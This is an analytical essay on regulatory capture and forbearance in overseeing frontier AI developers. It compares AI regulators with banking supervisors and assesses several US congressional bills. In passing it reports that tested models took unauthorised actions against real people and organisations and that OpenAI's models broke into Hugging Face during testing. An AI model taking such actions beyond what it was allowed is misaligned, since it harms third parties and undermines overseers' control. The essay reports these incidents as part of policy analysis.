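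An institute that embarrasses a developer could lose early access to its next model. UK AISI has not obviously held back for this reason. It disclosed that, during its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The disclosure also embarrassed the institute, which had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

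### Pay and the movement of staff

In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of about US$55,000 to US$120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could easily earn more than US$1 million, according to Transformer. The office also hires only EU citizens, and its hiring process takes months. UK AISI can pay above normal civil service rates and recruits from most countries.

Both bodies have hired from the industry. The AI Office's safety unit hired someone from Google, while UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such people know how developers work, and there appears to be no public evidence that they have favoured their former employers. The pay gap is more worrying, because an official who could later earn eight times as much at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with every developer.

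Former politicians and officials have also joined developers, as Osborne did. Anthropic has appointed a policy official from Donald Trump's first administration to its board while increasing its lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.

Keeping industry staff out of an agency has drawbacks too, since a ban on everyone who had worked at a developer would exclude many of the people best able to test frontier models. In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the government removed him within days because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (The Daily Signal, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026).

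### Lobbying and campaign money

The main study of how AI companies influence American policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates most of the current laws. The researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. They counted a policy as capture only if it harmed the public interest and industry influence had caused it.

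The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct lobbying (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9) followed. Only four said donations and gifts were currently important. Most were worried about weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

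Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. No interviewee worked for a developer at the time. The counts show which channels experts noticed but do not measure how much each one changed a policy. The study provides little evidence about enforcement, because no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

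According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year. The EU has since created an advisory forum for the AI Act, which in November 2026 elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views, according to Uuk. This gives civil society a seat, but not the power to prosecute that Ayres and Braithwaite would give their third party.

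More recent work is less cautious. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, map the ways companies influence regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes large political donations, former policymakers taking jobs with developers, and retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation and creates red tape. These examples show that companies have ways to influence regulation, but not what governments would have decided without that influence.

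Trump's executive order of June 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In May he cancelled the signing of an earlier version, saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. The Next Web reports that the final order replaced a mandatory 90-day review of new models with a voluntary 30-day one, and calls this a victory for the pro-industry faction in the White House. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the earlier version as voluntary too, and reports that many of the companies had planned to send executives to the signing. If so, some developers apparently supported a text that the president found too strict.

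Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, so campaign money can reach them more directly than it can reach EU officials. Elections also give them a reason to be tough, since suing an unpopular company can win votes.

### Governments with a stake in the industry

The AI Office enforces the AI Act and also "promotes an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI", in the European Commission's words. Ireland's financial regulator had a similar pair of duties before the country's banks collapsed. The office is part of the Commission, which has no plan to make it a separate agency. A document published by the Council of the EU defends this arrangement by pointing out that the Commission already enforces other laws, such as competition law. That is a reasonable argument that the Commission can act against large companies, but the Commission still has a conflict of interest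 because it also wants Europe to catch up in AI.

CAISI's conflict is more explicit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include testing American models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI is therefore supposed to look for dangers in the products of companies it also defends against foreign regulators.

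CAISI has also lost some independence from politicians. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd had asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026). NIST still lists guidance and news about Chinese models, but if CAISI keeps its findings on American models private, the public loses an independent view of them.

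Governments are also customers. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) notes that two American directives issued in June combine tighter security with faster adoption of advanced AI. An administration that relies on a model for its own work will find it harder to take it off the market. Such an administration can still be strict when it sees a threat to national security. According to The Daily Signal, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models in 2026 because of their hacking abilities.

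### The comparison with finance

Paech and Cohen (2026), in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ask what digital regulators can learn from finance. They use eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the later growth of digital finance. From these they identify six challenges:

- Supervisors know less than the firms they oversee.
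- They can miss risks that build up across a whole system.
- Rules do not keep up with the industry.
- Early decisions are hard to reverse later.
- Regulation may not achieve its aims.
- Countries struggle to coordinate.

They find that digital regulators face the same challenges, often in a harder form because the technology changes faster and algorithms are opaque. They conclude that governing this technology well will take resources on the scale of the financial reforms after 2008. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, adds that financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as a goal, whereas governments disagree about what digital regulation is for.

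The paper is convincing about information and cost, since AI agencies know less than developers and CAISI's budget is tiny. But in several of the worst banking cases, such as Washington Mutual, supervisors had seen the risk and not used their powers. Paech's statement that "You cannot act on a risk you cannot see" does not explain these cases.

Paech cites Silicon Valley Bank as an example of good preparation, because the authorities handled its failure with procedures they had designed in advance. But its supervisors had been slow to act before it failed. The difference between preventing a failure and handling it well matters for AI, where a good emergency plan may not be able to undo the harm.

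### Where AI differs from banking

Only a few companies train frontier models, so a small agency can get to know each of them, which should make minor breaches easier to notice and punish. But many other businesses and public bodies depend on their models. Suspending one would be very disruptive, so the regulator becomes more likely to show forbearance when a breach seems to call for suspension.

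AI also changes much faster than banking, which encourages forbearance in a slow regulator. If a regulator took 41 months to bring its first case, as ASIC did over fees for no service, a developer that replaced its leading model every five months would have done so about eight times. The developer could then argue that the problem no longer existed, and the regulator might be glad to agree. Rapid change could help a fast regulator, however, because firms have more reason to comply when they will face it again within months.

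The possibility of irreversible harm ought to make regulators stricter. A bank can refund its customers, but nobody can refund the victims of a catastrophe. The difficulty is that acting early usually looks like a mistake. Imagine that delaying a model costs US$100 million and that the disaster it might cause would cost US$20 billion. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above

100 / 20,000 = 0.005, or one in 200.

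If a regulator correctly delayed every model with a 1-in-200 chance of causing a disaster, it would delay an average of 199 harmless models for every dangerous one. Developers would complain about each delay, and few people would see the disasters that the regulator had prevented. This probably makes forbearance more likely before a first catastrophe. After one, forbearance would probably be less likely.

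Bank customers who lose money can complain, and complaints give a regulator both evidence and a reason to act. People who would be harmed by a future AI disaster don't know that yet, so they put less pressure on an agency that does nothing. The incidents of 2026 are a partial exception, because companies such as Hugging Face were identifiable victims. Even when people do complain, a regulator may not respond, and ASIC failed to act on many reports of misconduct.

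Regulators also lack settled measures of safety. UK AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer facing punishment could present its own tests with more favorable results, and an agency that expects to lose that dispute in court is more likely to forbear. Agreeing on a measure would not be enough, because banking had agreed measures of capital and they were too weak.

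Rivalry between countries also encourages leniency, particularly in the United States. Politicians now warn that strict supervision would give China the lead in AI, much as they once warned that it would drive banks out of London. Experts consulted by Wei and colleagues described companies making this argument to policymakers in 2024. Wong points out in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that governments may also loosen their rules to attract firms looking for a lenient regulator. The EU has less to lose from strict supervision because most of the leading developers are foreign, though it still wants access to their models and hopes to build rivals to them.

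### Could AI regulators be too strict?

A zealous regulator could also do harm if its strict rules entrench large developers, which can afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who regulate in haste turn to dominant companies for expertise and so invite capture. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval over open ones that the White House framework leaves out.

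SB 53 largely avoids this problem by applying its main duties only to large developers. One of Wei and colleagues' experts also thought that the cost of compliance hardly matters when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The White House framework is voluntary, so smaller developers object less to its strictness than to a few large companies helping to set terms that nobody else can read.

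*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a different kind of capture. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies could press a central regulator to restrict AI because it might threaten their incomes. This objection is serious for a regulator with power over every use of AI, but weaker for one that deals only with catastrophic risks, where those professions have less to gain.

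Strict enforcement could also make developers less candid. The EU investigations expected in December concern incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed themselves, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and other developers may decide not to search theirs if the main result is a large fine.

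The deterrence rule shows how large the discount for honesty has to be. Let *R* be the penalty for an incident that a developer reports, *H* the penalty for one that it hides and the regulator later discovers, and *p* the chance of discovery. A developer that cares only about money will report if

*R* < *p* × *H*.

If a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the fine for hiding it must be more than ten times the fine for an incident the developer reports. Otherwise, developers can expect to pay less by hiding incidents. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, so even if the Commission always imposed that maximum for concealment, the fine for a reported incident would have to stay below 0.3 percent. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would allow a fine of up to 1.5 percent. An agency that can find incidents itself can therefore impose larger fines for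 reported ones without giving developers a reason to hide them.

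## Which forms of AI oversight would meet the conditions?

Flexible oversight did badly in banking and aviation, but its supporters can argue that it suits AI better than detailed rules do, because nobody yet knows what the rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest version of this case, which doesn't rely on trusting developers.

### The case for starting with principles

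Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start mainly with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how developers comply, while governments would urgently build their own expertise. Over time the law would probably rely more on specific rules, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start.

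They base this advice on seven assumptions, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong:

- The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
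- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Banking partly supports the claims about poorly understood risks and new practices, since its detailed capital rules required far too little capital. But immature practices are hard to enforce, as the FSA's lawyers found when they considered a case over RBS's takeover of ABN AMRO. Some dangers of AI are also better understood now. After the incidents of 2026, for example, lawmakers could already require developers to confirm that a model can't reach the open internet before telling it that a hacking exercise is a simulation.

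Developers are probably best placed to invent safety practices, as drug companies were to catch faulty batches. But large banks also knew the most about their own loans, and letting them model their own capital requirements did not make RBS safer. Schuett and colleagues already assume that developers' incentives are wrong, which is why their proposal depends on close supervision.

The most important assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write rules. At RBS, a simple rule requiring more capital would have achieved more than the FSA's checks of the bank's risk models. Officials did judge practices accurately at Washington Mutual and the Irish bank with "failings at every level", so the assumption is partly right, but they then failed to act.

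Timing is also a problem, because a law based on principles can take effect almost at once, while a regulator with little expertise needs years to build enough to supervise closely. Until then, developers would have the law's flexibility without the supervision that is supposed to justify it.

Large developers can probably live with uncertain legal duties, but courts are less tolerant of them, as ASIC's responsible lending case against Westpac showed.

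Principles also will not turn into rules by themselves. In Ireland, the principles-based approach became an argument against requiring compliance statements from directors. Firms comfortable with a principle have a reason to resist each rule that would replace it. A legal deadline for writing the first rules would make it harder for a regulator to keep postponing them.

### When guidance weakens a duty

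A regulator can also weaken a principle by explaining how to comply with it. Suppose the law requires developers to keep catastrophic risk below an acceptable level. At developers' request, the regulator publishes guidance that recommends a risk assessment, certain tests and a monitoring system. A developer that follows every step and still releases a dangerous model can argue that it did what the regulator asked. In practice, the duty to achieve an outcome has become a duty of due diligence, or reasonable care.

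Much regulation already leans this way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined British regulation of online platforms and financial services, data protection law, and the EU's AI Act. Under all of them, companies comply mainly by setting up a process to identify risks, introduce safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. The paper adds that legal responsibility for what a human agent or a machine does usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and took precautions against it. This test would give a developer a good defence whenever its model did something nobody had predicted.

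Due diligence is sometimes the fairer standard, because no developer can guarantee how a model will behave. Guidance also makes breaches easier to prove, since a court can check whether a developer took a listed step. A regulator could keep these benefits by stating that its guidance describes the minimum and that following it is not a complete defence.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose to solve the shortage of public expertise by creating a market for regulation. A government would choose the outcome it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome, and companies would have to hire one of them. The private regulator would set detailed requirements, check whether its clients met them and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to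 encourage better methods, such as software that automatically samples and audits a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also work in several countries if each licensed it. When they wrote the paper, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark with Anthropic.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The manufacturers of materials used on Grenfell Tower and the lender Countrywide had that kind of choice. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark propose that a government license only regulators that achieve the required outcome.

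That could work for frequent harms, such as fraudulent payments, because a government can count them. Catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a government wants evidence that a private regulator's clients cause fewer than one catastrophe in every 1,000 years of a developer's operation. By the statistical rule applied earlier to nuclear meltdowns, this would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. With five developers, that is

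3,000 / 5 = 600 years.

The government would have to judge private regulators by their methods instead, which requires the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every circumstance, and preventing AI catastrophes may be one of the exceptions.

### An industry body under a public supervisor

Another option is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA. It writes rules for them, usually with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can fine, suspend or expel members. The SEC can review those penalties and can also investigate and sue brokers itself.

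An AI version would be a body that every frontier developer had to join, and a public regulator would approve its rules. This is close to Braithwaite's 1982 scheme, except that the industry would write the rules collectively. Written rules would be easier to enforce than principles. Developers also have a shared stake in each other's conduct, and the body could give them a way to act on it, as INPO does for nuclear companies.

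An industry body for AI developers would have few members, so it would depend heavily on each one's fees. FINRA has thousands of members and can offend any one of them without risking much of its income. If five AI developers shared the costs equally, each would provide 20 percent of the body's income, a larger share than the Office of Thrift Supervision received from Washington Mutual. The members would also be competitors, and might use the rules to burden smaller rivals. A compulsory fee set by law would protect the body's income, and a board with a majority from outside the industry would make collusion harder. Even with both safeguards, the body could miss serious misconduct. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor, but neither they nor the SEC stopped his investment fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

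Congress has considered a much weaker form of cooperation. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) described a bill in July that would let developers coordinate, including through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they first gave written notice. This might help developers that want to slow down but fear losing customers to rivals. As described, though, the bill would permit cooperation without requiring it, which makes it more like Responsible Care than FINRA.

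### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

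**Government evaluators inside companies.** The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the strictest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before a company released them or used them internally, and models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the bill by saying that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, as one of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. The bill is still a discussion draft, released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

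This would provide better verification than the state laws, because developers could not choose the evaluators or send them away. METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but only with the company's consent. The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to enforce in court, but a limit on capabilities would be harder because a developer could dispute how to measure them.

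Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue the developer even if the regulator preferred to negotiate, so the developer could still be punished. Liability is less useful for the worst disasters, because a developer might owe much more than it could pay.

The main objection is that the government isn't ready to do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, supports licensing private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a blueprint for federal regulation because its audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that nobody has developed. But private verifiers would lack those tests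 too. Their main advantage is that they can pay higher salaries, and Congress could narrow that gap by giving CAISI more money and freedom over pay.

Delay is a more serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. A developer that replaced its leading model every five months would release three more in that time.

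**Approval before release.** Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. The bill relies on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

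Under MONITOR, an AI model could not be released until the regulator approved it, so inaction would keep the model off the market. ASIC's inaction, by contrast, let firms continue charging fees. An official who wanted to be lenient would have to approve the release, which would create a record and make someone responsible for the decision.

The 737 MAX is a counterexample, because the FAA had to approve it and did so without fully understanding MCAS. Approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and an agency may be slow to admit that it approved something dangerous. American aviation deals with that reluctance by having a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigate crashes, and AI could have an equivalent. Approval at release would also come too late for dangers that arise earlier, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The SAFE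 AI Act's tests before internal use are better suited to those dangers.

**A regulator without binding safety standards.** Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. She published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it contains no binding federal safety standards. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the July version would have worked.

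A developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit if it had revenue above US$50 million and had spent at least US$1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer with US$5 billion in revenue and US$10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would qualify. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

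The July version had much of what the state laws lack. The new regulator would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Fines could reach US$1 million per violation per day, or US$10 million for defying an emergency order. A provisional emergency order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

The weak point is the verifier's benchmark, which was whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits of US$50 billion and thinks a catastrophe would cost US$1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below

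50 / 1,000 = 0.05, or one in 20.

Most people would consider that chance far too high, and a developer could dispute every number in the calculation. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the July bill's approach by arguing that verifiers can adapt as capabilities and best practices change, whereas technical standards written into law cannot. This is a good argument against putting a testing protocol in a statute, but a weaker one against letting the regulator set a maximum acceptable risk, which does not have to change whenever the tests do.

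The July version would also have blocked new state requirements on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had argued that a predecessor of the bill would do more harm than good because it overrode state AI laws so broadly. The updated bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Developers would face some overlapping requirements, but a state attorney general could still sue them if the federal regulator was too timid to act.

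Some outside auditing may start before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### How the designs compare

The table scores each design, as written, against the conditions. It leaves out the condition of a stable political mandate, because no law can prevent a later government from pressing for leniency. The sanctions column shows only whether penalties could exceed the gain from a breach, since nobody can know whether a future regulator would impose them. The scores for the FRONTIER Act are based on the July summary and the later changes that Hashim and colleagues describe.

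| Design | Sanctions | Verification | Provable standards | Independent regulator | Outside scrutiny | Shared stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | ? | Not met |
| Industry body like FINRA | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| SAFE AI Act | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | ? | Not met |
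| MONITOR Act | Met | Partly met | ? | Partly met | ? | Not met |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not met |

All three bills only partly meet the independence condition because the Commerce Department also promotes American industry. The FRONTIER Act does well on outside scrutiny because developers would publish their frameworks and redacted audit reports, and state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports. Its daily fines could add up to a large sum over a long breach, but a single day's fine would be small for a developer with billions in revenue.

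### Applying the Australian remedies

ASIC had strong powers too, so Hayne focused on how it decided whether to use them. An AI regulator could adopt his approach under any of these designs.

Oversight would begin with a presumption of formal action for serious breaches. The regulator could list these in advance, including lying about a safety test, hiding an incident and releasing a model without a required test. It would ask a court to decide the consequences of each breach, or make a formal finding itself if it had that power, unless it recorded a public-interest reason not to. It would reserve small fixed penalties for failings such as late paperwork. Under this approach, the European Commission would use its "technical compliance dialogues" to settle uncertain questions, but not as its usual response to a serious breach.

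Litigation is slow, however, and Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk when AI acts autonomously. An AI regulator would therefore also need the power to restrict a model while the case continues, a kind of power that ASIC seldom needed against the banks.

If the European Commission followed Hayne's advice, it would generally settle a case by making a provider's commitments binding only if the provider admitted breaking a specific duty. Providers would resist, because their victims could use an admission in other lawsuits. But ANZ admitted misconduct in four cases once ASIC had shown that it was willing to sue.

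Enforcement staff would work separately from supervisors. This matters most for the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would work daily alongside the developer's employees and might come to share their outlook. The evaluators could gather evidence while a team elsewhere decided what to do with it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act went further by leaving civil penalty cases to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. Like the separate enforcement agency that Hayne considered, this arrangement would still depend on supervisors to pass on the evidence.

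Finally, an outside body would review the regulator. The July bill would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Congress would also have received reports on the Commerce Secretary's use of emergency orders. Neither kind of report would reveal much about forbearance, when a regulator does not use its powers. A reviewer would need to see every serious breach the regulator knew about, how long the regulator took to decide what to do, and its reasons for not acting. Some of this would have to stay confidential for security reasons, but the reviewer could publish the totals.

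### One missed test, two responses

A hypothetical developer's framework says that outside experts will test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. The test takes three weeks. The developer releases a model on 1 March without the test and earns an extra US$30 million in profit. An employee tells the regulator in April.

Under a negotiated response, the regulator asks the developer how it wants to resolve the matter. The developer replies that it relied on test results from an earlier, similar model. The two sides discuss whether the framework allowed this. The experts finish the missing test on 30 May, 90 days after release, and the model passes. In June the developer amends its framework to allow testing up to 60 days after release. In September it pays US$1 million and promises to keep better records, but admits only that the regulator had "concerns".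 By then it has released another model under the weaker framework. If it skips a test again, the regulator will have no established first breach to cite.

Under a litigated response, the regulator demands the testing records in April and tells the developer to start the test immediately. A separate enforcement team decides within weeks to sue. The team must prove what the framework required on 1 March and that the developer had not run the test, but it need not show that the model was dangerous. Passing the test later is no defence. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied and the violation lasted until the test was complete, the maximum fine would be US$90 million. The developer might admit the breach and agree to pay US$60 million, subject to a judge's approval.

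The developer might also fight the case for two years and win, particularly if its framework promised only "appropriate" testing. The regulator would then have to tighten its minimum requirements for frameworks, but at least every developer would know what the law required.

The difference matters more when developers can predict which response they will get. Suppose the negotiating regulator obtains the US$60 million penalty in one of every 20 cases it discovers and settles the others for US$1 million. A developer that knows the regulator will discover its breach can expect to pay

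0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.95, or about US$4 million.

That is much less than the US$30 million gain, so even perfect detection would not deter a developer that cared only about money. If the litigating regulator obtains the penalty in four of every five cases, the expected cost of a discovered breach is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 1 = 48.2, or about US$48 million.

This would deter the developer if the chance of discovery is above 30 / 48.2, or about 62 percent. A regulator that relies on whistleblowers is unlikely to discover that large a share of missed tests. An evaluator or auditor who checks the testing records before each release probably could.

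Neither response would have protected the public during the 90 days before the experts finished the test. The July bill's emergency orders might not have helped, because they required a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and without the test nobody knew how dangerous the model was. Under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could have blocked the model's release until it saw the results.
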